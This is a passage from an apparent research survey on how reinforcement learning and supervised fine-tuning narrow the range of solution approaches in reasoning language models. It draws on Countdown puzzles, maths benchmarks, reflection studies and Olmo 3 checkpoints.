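A model is more likely to succeed from an opening it no longer chooses if it once chose that opening fairly often. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model had chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never chose in 320 attempts at step 275. Given these openings, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of attempts and the step-50 model 47.5%, a difference within the margin of error. In a broader set of 276 openings that the late model never chose, drawn from other puzzles, it completed only 8.7% of attempts.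 "Open inside" therefore describes the openings that the model once chose fairly often much better than the rest.

The opening of the final answer can also differ from the first thing the model tries in its trace. In the GRPO run, entropy over the openings of answers fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats, while entropy over the openings of the reasoning fell from 2.225 to 0.081 nats. Late in training, the model apparently began almost every trace the same way but still reached answers with different openings. Some of the remaining variation in answers must therefore have arisen during the trace.

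### Attempts to bring the alternatives back

If the model can still complete some of the approaches it has abandoned, making it start them should recover coverage. Zhou and Li tried several ways of doing this on 100 of the puzzles, with 64 attempts each.

| Change to the step-275 PPO model | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
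| Force a different first operator | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in the step-50 model's token scores while writing the answer | 0.269 | 0.105 |
| Mix in those scores during the reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average layers 20–28 with those of the step-50 model | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging the layers worked best for a single model, raising coverage by 37% without a measurable loss of accuracy. Taking half the attempts from the earlier checkpoint almost doubled coverage but cut pass@1 by more than 40%, because the earlier model was much less accurate. Both methods require a checkpoint saved before the narrowing.

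Zhou and Li argue that changes to the early reasoning succeed while surface changes fail. The table supports this only in part. Asking for another method, raising the temperature and mixing scores during the reasoning all increased coverage by about the same small amount, though they count only the last as a success. In a separate test with 320 attempts per puzzle, a much higher temperature of 2.0, combined with a filter against very unlikely tokens, had a larger effect, raising coverage from 0.108 to 0.194 and lowering pass@1 from 0.284 to 0.238.

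The GRPO run also does not fit the pattern. The theory predicts no benefit from mixing in the earlier model's scores only while the model writes the answer, but doing so slightly increased the variety of first operations. The success of layer averaging does not show that openings are the cause either, because the averaged layers affect every token in the trace.

A more direct test spread attempts evenly over all the openings that a solver had found to work. This raised coverage at step 275 by 0.077 compared with ordinary sampling that used the same number of tokens. It made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings. This supports the account, but the method has little practical use because it needs a solver that has already found the answers.

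### Does the same thing happen in ordinary mathematics?

No program can list every way to solve a typical mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in a trace as a proxy for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions trained by the SimpleRL project, using 64 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one. It fell by about 70% among correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so a drop in mistakes cannot explain the loss of variety. Some models from other training pipelines kept much more variety in their first calculations.

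After reinforcement learning, a model can stop using one method for a problem and still be able to solve it. In one problem that both models could solve, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He baked 15 more than he meant to, dropped 5 and had 110 left. The seven-billion-parameter starting model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The SimpleRL version never did so in 64 attempts, and it set up an equation in 53 of them. Average pass@64 across the six benchmarks barely changed at either size, going from 0.754 to 0.760 in the smaller model and staying at 0.774 in the larger.

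That result fits poorly with a finding by Yu and colleagues, who saw signs that models which kept more of their approaches also had a higher pass@64, though they describe the association as exploratory. Variety probably matters most on problems where the favoured approach often fails, and averaging over six benchmarks can hide those problems.

The trained model could usually still solve a problem when given a first calculation that it no longer chose. Zhou and Li gave it first calculations that the starting model had used but the trained model had not used in 64 attempts. It then reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, about the same as for the larger set that included calculations it still used. However, the starting model had favoured these calculations, so they resemble the 28 once-common Countdown openings more than the 276 neglected ones.

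In a mathematical trace, hundreds of tokens may remain after the first calculation, compared with six to ten after a Countdown opening. Zhou and Li describe carrying out a long solution as a second bottleneck. On four-number Countdown puzzles, they found that the late model's advantage over the step-50 model shrank as more of the calculation remained. Longer solutions also offer more chances to change approach, and those later choices can't be seen from the first calculation. When Zhou and Li compared the probabilities that the starting and trained models gave to the same mathematical traces, the difference was larger early on, but it was spread over a broad stretch with no sudden jump at the first calculation.

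Independent evidence from larger models also points to the beginning of a trace, though less exclusively. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RLVR-trained versions on competition problems. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. On average, the changes were largest near the beginning, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again near the end, but individual traces had large changes throughout.

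The team then had the starting model write each trace, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed strongly. About 38 effective substitutions per response raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, which matched the more conservatively trained version. In the reverse experiment, about 29 substitutions from the starting model erased that version's gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions increased, so the benefit did not depend on a single decision at the start. These experiments show where accuracy improves, but they do not test whether alternative correct approaches disappear at the same places.

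### The tokens where a trace can branch

Researchers looked for branching points throughout a trace before they looked for them at its opening. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The high-entropy tokens often included words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction. The low-entropy tokens tended to complete words or expressions. Making the choice of token less random at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than doing so elsewhere.

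They then trained models using updates only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6% with updates from all tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model gained less than one point. Training only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after ordinary training, and entropy at the most uncertain positions tended to rise. That run used a looser clipping rule meant to preserve exploration, so it does not show that training always preserves the alternatives at branching points.

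High entropy is an imperfect sign of a branch in the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" versus "company's", where entropy may be high although the choice has no important effect. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that high-entropy tokens cluster in narrow stretches of a trace, so branching at each one would repeatedly explore almost the same point.

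Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, measured the consequences directly. At sampled positions, they tried several next tokens, let the model finish each trace and compared the success rates. They define a position's forking value as

$$\nu_t = \operatorname{Var}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\, Q(s_t, v)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $Q(s_t, v)$ is the probability of a correct final answer after next token $v$. If two equally likely tokens lead to success 80% and 20% of the time, the forking value is 0.09. If both lead to success half the time, it is zero, although the entropy is the same. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each response held about two thirds of the total forking value. The choice mattered most at the very top of the ranking, in about two tokens per response.

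This largely confirms that a minority of tokens decides whether a trace succeeds. It is less informative about breadth, because choosing between two approaches that work equally well doesn't change the success rate. On the counting problem from the first section, the choice between subtraction and blocks would have a forking value of zero if the model carried out both equally well, but losing either approach would reduce breadth.

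A group of rollouts can miss a rare option at a single branch just as it can miss a rare approach. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that once one token dominates at a branching point, most rollouts that reach it follow similar paths. This can happen as early as the first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 65% on GSM8K, and its twentieth most likely about 0.001%. Yet the model's accuracy was 87.7% when they forced it to begin with the most likely token and 85.4% with the twentieth. GRPO training made the most likely token even more dominant. When Kim and No varied the first token, the responses also varied more in meaning, even with that token excluded from the comparison. Their measure does not identify solution methods, so some of this variety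 may come from different explanations of the same method.

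## Do long traces search among approaches, or mostly confirm the first one?

A model that starts a trace with its most likely approach could still switch to another thousands of tokens later, but studies of long traces suggest that switching often doesn't help solve the problem. Before its first answer, the model may switch repeatedly without finishing any approach. Once it has an answer, it mostly repeats or rechecks it.

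### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 rollouts from each model. Another language model marked every line in the traces that stated a candidate answer. Human annotators checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate as reflection, and classified each reflection by whether the next candidate differed from the previous one and whether it was correct.

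More than 90% of reflections kept the existing answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one. According to the paper, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The table below uses a slightly lower range for token use, 15% to 41%, calculated from the paper's average token counts for each model.

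| Model | How it learned to reason | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens after first answer | Wrong first answers put right (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 20% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | RL | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | RL | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | RL | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% | 8% |
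| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 62.3% | 65.1% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 79.8% | 81.4% | 25% | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracies. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 10.9% of its first answers wrong and 9.4% of its final ones, so it corrected a net one in seven or so of its mistakes. This is a fairer measure of self-correction than the 2% figure, because a correct first answer needs no correction. Kang and colleagues also had the marking model record every restatement of an answer, so a trace that repeats its answer five times adds several confirmations to the count.

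Reflection raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.6 points on OlympiadBench, but changed it by only −1.2 to +2.1 points on AIME 2024. The two AIME competitions supply 1,920 of each model's 3,427 rollouts, so the pooled counts of reflections are weighted towards problems where reflection helped little. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidates per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. When Kang and colleagues stopped this model at its first candidate, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

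Once a model has reached the right answer, it tends to keep it as it reasons further. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled four continuations from each of 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's trace already contained the right answer. At 348 of those points, all four continuations kept it.

Wrong answers are less stable, but many persist too. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two models for an immediate answer and for an answer after full reasoning, using three benchmarks outside mathematics. When the immediate answer was wrong, full reasoning gave the same wrong answer in 26% to 62% of cases. The highest rates came from a set of story problems with only a few answer options, where two separate mistakes will often produce the same answer.

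Models may be able to correct more of their mistakes than they usually do. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes most reflection after an answer as shallow self-monitoring, but reports that asking for fuller reflection fixed 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had failed. Any second attempt might have fixed some of those cases.

### Does training improve the checking or the first answer?

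Half of the eight models in the table learned to reason by imitating another model's traces, so the survey does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues therefore compared two other models before and after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the improvement was in the accuracy of the first answer, which rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model. The gain from reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

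This can be reconciled with the finding by Setlur and colleagues that training rewards checking and retrying, although the two seem to conflict. A model can check an intermediate step, such as a partial product in a long multiplication, before it proposes a final answer. Kang and colleagues' method would attribute the benefit of that check to the first answer.

They also tested what a model learns by imitating traces with different amounts of reflection. They collected traces that stated the right answer more than six times, cut them after each of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model write a final answer for each shortened trace. All six training sets contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions and the set with the longest covered 3,405. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set.

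When the training traces came from Qwen3-8B, cutting them at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for 0.3, although the models used about 5,600 more tokens per trace on reflection. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model learns several ways to solve the same problem from reflective traces, which improves its first attempt. They did not sort the reflections by method to test this.

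Training models on more examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting their own wrong answers. Across five further training sets, the share of problems whose trace included a successful correction ranged from 0% to 100%. After a model gave a wrong candidate answer, the chance that its next one was right stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend as that share increased.

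The main weakness of this method for measuring breadth is that it cannot detect approaches tried before the first answer, where models spend most of their tokens. On the counting problem, a trace that starts the subtraction, abandons it and finishes with the blocks would contain two approaches but no reflection. A trace that gets 800 by subtraction and then 800 again by blocks would count as a confirmation, although the second method adds breadth as well as a check. The balance between exploring and checking can also change during training. A later section covers models that learn to open parallel branches, using them to explore early in training and to check later on.

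### Can a trace recover from a bad start?

If a model mostly builds on what it has already written, a poor opening should make a wrong answer more likely. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the model continue 16 times from each opening. Final accuracy fell as the openings got longer. They call this tunnel vision and conclude that flawed early tokens lock the model into a poor line of reasoning.

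Some decline was bound to appear, however, because they chose the openings from failures. Let $v$ be the model's success rate on a problem, and $V_t$ its success rate when it continues from the first $t$ tokens of a particular trace. Across all traces, $V_t$ averages $v$. Across failed traces, it averages

$$v - \frac{\text{Var}(V_t)}{1-v}$$

Suppose that after 800 tokens, half of all traces have a 50% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. The overall success rate is 30%, but new continuations from the openings of failed traces succeed only 24% of the time. The chance of success varies more between traces as they proceed, so this second rate falls with longer openings even if the model is good at recovering from mistakes. The size of the fall shows how much of the outcome the opening has settled, but not whether the cause was a wrong approach, a misread question or an arithmetic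 slip.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as a trace's first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer was right 40% less often on average. This comparison has a similar problem, because harder questions lead to more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers. Liao and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty, which only partly removes the problem.

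Their benchmark of 53 competition questions is better controlled. Each question comes with a flawed first step that another model wrote, and the tested model has to continue from it. Compared with starting afresh, most of the eight models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, while the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. These losses are probably a better estimate of how much a bad start lowers accuracy on hard problems, although Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which two smaller models had failed to recover.

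Further training may make a model more dependent on its opening. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost 3.7 points, while two models that other developers had trained further from it lost 9.4 and 9.5. This evidence is weak because the difference is about three questions.

### Thinking traps

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the mistake that sends a trace wrong. They define a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment that later reflection, checking or alternative attempts fail to undo. The commitment may be a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification, but it must substantially restrict the reasoning that follows, so minor arithmetic slips don't count.

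A judge model found traps in 89% of 484 failed traces on hard mathematics problems. The rate was 93% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 80% for a 120-billion-parameter one. In a related measurement, 44% of traps fell within the first fifth of the trace.

A high rate is unsurprising because every failed trace contains some mistake, and the judge knew the right answer and was told to find one trap if it could. The 89% figure also leaves out traces that recovered. Chen, Yu and colleagues' larger dataset includes 200 problems that three of the four models solved, with at most one trace per model on each problem, so at most 200 of these traces failed. Since 313 of them contained a wrong commitment of this kind, at least 113 recovered and reached the right answer.

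Their restart experiment is more informative. They cut failed traces at different points and had the model continue from there.

| Model | Cut just before the trap | Cut at a later attempt at repair | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 13.9% right | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment worked better than letting the model try to repair it, even when the model continued from a passage where it was already questioning its assumption or proposing another method. Mistaken text therefore seems to hold a model back. But even without that text, more than 80% of the restarts failed. On these problems, the model usually makes the same mistake again or makes a different one.

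### Switching without finishing

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like the opposite failure, underthinking, which it defines as abandoning promising lines of reasoning too early. The study looked mainly at QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. A judge model divided each trace into "thoughts" wherever an expression such as "alternatively" marked a real change of direction. Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between thoughts. Most of the extra switches came from the greater length, since wrong answers switched only about 1.6 times as often per token.

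In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 thoughts. The first was sound and ended after 411 tokens, but the model moved on, wrote another 7,270 tokens and finally guessed. Wang, Liu and colleagues measure this kind of waste over $N$ wrong answers as

$$U = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the length of trace $i$ in tokens and $c_i$ the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If there is no correct thought, $c_i$ equals $n_i$, so the trace counts as having no waste. The example scores 0.95. Averages ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across models and benchmarks, so by this measure a large part of a typical failed trace came after the model had found a workable idea.

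They also report that more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. This figure may be much too high, because the models that judged the thoughts accepted about 18% of incorrect ones in a validation test. If such errors were independent, a trace of ten thoughts, all incorrect, would have an 87% chance of appearing to contain a correct one.

Better evidence comes from changing how often a model switches approach. Wang, Liu and colleagues made QwQ-32B-Preview less likely to produce the tokens that introduce a new thought, and it became more accurate on all three sets of test problems without further training, so at least some of its switches were premature. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more premature switching on harder problems and in wrong answers, but difficulty could explain both patterns, since a model may keep changing direction because it cannot solve the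 problem. Neither paper compares models before and after reinforcement learning.

Frequent switching and heavy confirmation can occur in the same trace. On the counting problem, a model might begin the subtraction, spend two lines on blocks of 15, consider listing remainders, return to the subtraction, get 800 and redo the calculation three times. Wang, Liu and colleagues would count three switches, and Kang and colleagues would count three confirmations, although the model developed only one approach.

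The timing of exploration and verification is consistent with traces mostly confirming their first approach. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models by their role in solving a problem. In the reasoning models, exploration was most common early in the trace, and verification became more common towards the end. Liao and colleagues found that a trace's first step resembled its final conclusion more closely than later steps did, which could mean that models tend to return to their first idea. The resemblance may also arise because openings and conclusions both restate the question.

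### Does reinforcement learning increase backtracking?

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) provide some contrary evidence in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They applied reinforcement learning to a 15-billion-parameter model that had not previously been trained with it, using problems from five domains and a penalty for traces approaching the length limit. They then had another model divide traces on AIME 2025 into steps and classify each step. Four of the categories count as non-linear reasoning, in which the trace does more than work forward from one result to the next.

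| Type of step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Setting a subgoal | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Working backwards from the goal | about 0% | 1.0% |
| All non-linear steps | about 11% | about 17% |
| Non-productive steps | 21.4% | 14.2% |

Non-linear reasoning clearly became more common, and the average trace shortened from 16,600 tokens to 11,300, which does not fit the idea that reinforcement learning simply adds more repetition. However, about half of the increase was verification, which is mostly depth. Backtracking, the category closest to trying another approach, rose by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because non-productive steps fell and so raised the share of everything else. As a share of productive steps, backtracking rose from 7.1% to 7.5%.

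The length penalty may have caused some of these changes, since it discourages filler. Pardinas and colleagues describe their results but do not claim to have found the mechanism.

The labels are also only loosely related to breadth. A step counts as backtracking if the model abandons a failed line for an alternative, whether it then develops that alternative for 3,000 tokens or drops it after one sentence. The alternative may also be a small variation on the same approach. Solving the problem again by a second method could count as non-productive, because the classifier's instructions assign any step that reaches an already established result to that category. A drop in non-productive steps could therefore hide a loss of breadth.

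Li and colleagues' labels have a similar limitation. They label a sentence as exploration when it is tentative, with words such as "maybe" or "suspect", but a model can be tentative about the next step of the approach it is already using. Five open reasoning models were less likely to be right when exploration took up more of the trace, but more likely when it led to a review of progress or a fresh analysis of the problem. Problem difficulty could again partly explain these correlations.

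## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or the training that comes before it?

Many reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, so either stage could be responsible for a finished model's lack of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. The reasoning version lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning began. Other experiments show that reinforcement learning also reduces variety in models that have had no SFT, so both stages can contribute.

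### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The Think version of Olmo 3 began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained it to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and repeated the three stages with data from more sources and no reasoning traces. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

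Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They measured diversity by turning each output into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
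| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93% |

This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. By the time it started in Think, only about a third of the original diversity remained. On GSM8K, where Instruct still had most of its diversity after DPO, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models learned little on that benchmark, answering 50% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with about 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes a model's accuracy will probably not change its diversity much either.

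Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so their figures describe only the final write-ups. A model could reason in several ways and still write up its answers similarly. This may explain why Matsutani and colleagues found the opposite effect when they compared whole traces. In their study, using SFT to imitate a stronger model increased the variety of correct traces.

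### Fewer mistakes or fewer correct answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied outputs even if it keeps every correct method. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues computed diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is

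$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

If diversity falls from 0.20 to 0.10 over all outputs and from 0.16 to 0.10 over correct ones, narrowing among correct outputs accounts for 60% of the loss. The actual shares were 83% for following instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and under 10% for two programming benchmarks. In mathematics, the narrowing among correct answers was small in absolute terms because the base model's correct answers were already much alike. Their effective number fell from about 1.7 before training to between 1.3 and 1.6 afterwards.

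### How imitation narrows a model

SFT can also reduce pass@k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that pass@1 rose steadily during SFT while pass@k fell quickly. A related workshop paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, reports that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. Averaging the final SFT weights with those of an early checkpoint recovered almost all of the loss, so the model had mostly stopped using the lost solutions rather than forgotten them. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also gave better results with less data.

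Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not have to narrow the range of solutions a model produces. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture in its training data, so if half the solutions to a problem use one method and half use another, the ideal model will split its attempts equally. But most datasets contain only one or a few solutions per problem. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that narrowing comes from "forks in the road", points where a solution takes one of several plausible paths without giving a reason. The model cannot learn how to choose between the paths, so it learns to pick one confidently based on irrelevant cues.

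They tested this on a puzzle in which two chains of equations start from the same variable and only one leads to the target. A model working forwards must pick a chain at the first step, but one working backwards from the target does not. With forward solutions, pass@k for larger values of *k* rose and then fell as SFT continued, while with backward solutions it stayed near 100%. It also stayed high when forward solutions began with a sentence explaining which chain to follow, so working forwards did not by itself cause the fall.

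A model that picks a chain at random has a 99.6% chance of trying the right one within eight attempts, but a model that makes the same guess every time it sees a puzzle, and is right on half the puzzles, solves only half however many attempts it gets. As in the mazes described earlier, coverage falls even though each puzzle has only one correct path.

In a second experiment, which is closer to a choice between methods, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues fine-tuned small models on GSM8K solutions, half in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each question came with only one kind of solution, the models learned to answer a given question almost always in code or almost always in language, and pass@k at large *k* eventually fell sharply. When each question came with both kinds, pass@k was nearly stable. The overall mixture was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether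 the model saw alternative solutions to the same problem.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports a similar pattern in board games. Supervised fine-tuning often reduced a model's entropy more than the gain in accuracy required, and training on several optimal moves per position prevented part of this loss.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues also ran GRPO on the equation puzzle after one pass of SFT. Coverage shrank in the models that had learned forward solutions but not in those that had learned backward ones. They conclude that the data matter as well as the algorithm. But the models trained on backward solutions quickly became almost perfect, so reinforcement learning may have preserved their coverage only because it had little left to change.

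### Can too much SFT make reinforcement learning fail?

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for up to 5.8 passes over 5,000 programming problems. They then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from five checkpoints, with three random seeds. The table compares the least and most heavily fine-tuned checkpoints.

| | 1 pass of SFT | 5.8 passes of SFT |
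|---|---|---|
| Entropy before RL (nats) | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| pass@1 before RL | 15.1% | 18.7% |
| pass@10 before RL | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Best pass@10 during RL, 20 attempts per problem | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| pass@10 after RL, 128 attempts per problem | 59.7% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst during it, although the gap was much smaller in the final, larger sample. Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to low entropy. In their account, the eight rollouts in a group become nearly identical and earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $g$ has no reward differences with probability

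$$p^g+(1-p)^g$$

With groups of eight, more than half have no signal when $p$ is below 8.3%. In one run from the 5.8-pass checkpoint, accuracy on the test problems had fallen to 2.0% by step 200. At that accuracy, 85% of groups would have no signal.

The formula explains why a model whose accuracy has fallen to 2% struggles to recover, but not why it fell. Before reinforcement learning, by the formula, 19% of groups provide no signal for the heavily trained checkpoint, compared with 27% for the lightly trained one, so the heavily trained checkpoint started with slightly more to learn from. A lack of updates would also leave accuracy unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay did further damage, but they did not test this.

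There is also no good evidence that the rollouts were nearly identical at the start. If they had been, pass@10 would have been close to pass@1, but it was almost four times as high. The entropy figures cover only the first token after the prompt.

Two further results weaken the entropy explanation. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the same fine-tuning more than halved entropy, yet pass@10 still peaked at 86% to 89% whichever checkpoint reinforcement learning started from. Aphale and Liu also tried to restore entropy in the Qwen model with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token. This made reinforcement learning worse, with a best pass@10 of 21.4% in a single run. Long SFT harmed this Qwen model's later training, but low entropy may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

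### Does direct reinforcement learning narrow more than a staged pipeline?

Zhou and Li's pipeline comparison might suggest that SFT protects a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model cut the average entropy of the first calculation from 1.063 to 0.744 nats. In Olmo 3, this entropy was 1.189 nats after SFT and 1.137 after the full pipeline, while pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%. On the cookie problem, the Qwen model stopped working backwards, but Olmo 3 still did so in 6 of 64 attempts.

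The 4% fall in Olmo 3 understates the effect of reinforcement learning, because DPO first raised entropy to 1.269 and reinforcement learning then lowered it by about 10%. That is still much less than the 30% fall in Qwen. But the two models differ in pretraining, data and reinforcement learning recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of SFT. It also leaves out the Olmo 3 base model, so it misses the step from base model to SFT, where Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss.

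Reinforcement learning also caused little narrowing in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger model's traces. Its pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on GSM8K and 9.9 on MATH500, while first-calculation entropy rose slightly on one benchmark and fell slightly on the other. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model, as direct training on Qwen shows, but it does not always do so.

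Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment is better controlled, because SFT and GRPO started from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For SFT, a solver supplied up to eight solutions per puzzle, chosen to have different openings. Solution coverage is again measured over 320 attempts per puzzle.

| Training | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.268 |
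| SFT, 1 solution per puzzle | 0.120 | 0.471 |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 0.221 | 0.551 |
| SFT, 4 solutions | 0.333 | 0.709 |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 0.293 | 0.766 |

Coverage rose with the number of solutions per puzzle, though not quite as regularly as Zhou and Li claim, since a different selection of four solutions reached 0.779. The amount of training data is unlikely to explain the rise, because a smaller four-solution set did slightly better than the one in the table.

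Early GRPO and SFT on single solutions had almost the same accuracy and coverage. As training continued, GRPO gained accuracy but lost coverage, whereas SFT on more solutions improved both. This is good evidence that a model can become more accurate at Countdown without narrowing. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is to blame, because none of the SFT models reached GRPO's final accuracy, and because the solver gave them alternatives that GRPO would have had to discover.

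### Does varied SFT protect a model during reinforcement learning?

Zhou and Li also continued training the four-solution model with GRPO for 500 steps. Response entropy averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates, which they interpret as a return of concentration. They do not report solution coverage after this training, and entropy alone cannot show how many different solutions the model still produced.

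Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) report such a count in *EliteReplay*, for a task in which a model turns questions into database queries. They treat two correct queries as different strategies if their structure differs, for example if one joins two tables and the other uses a nested query. Starting from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, they prepared two sets of the model's own correct solutions, one from ordinary sampling and the other from a search for different approaches.

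| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Correct strategies in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 73.6% | not stated |
| SFT on ordinary solutions | at most 37% | about 66% | not stated |
| SFT on varied solutions | at most 37% | 74.6% | not stated |
| GRPO | 52–56% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| SFT on varied solutions, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

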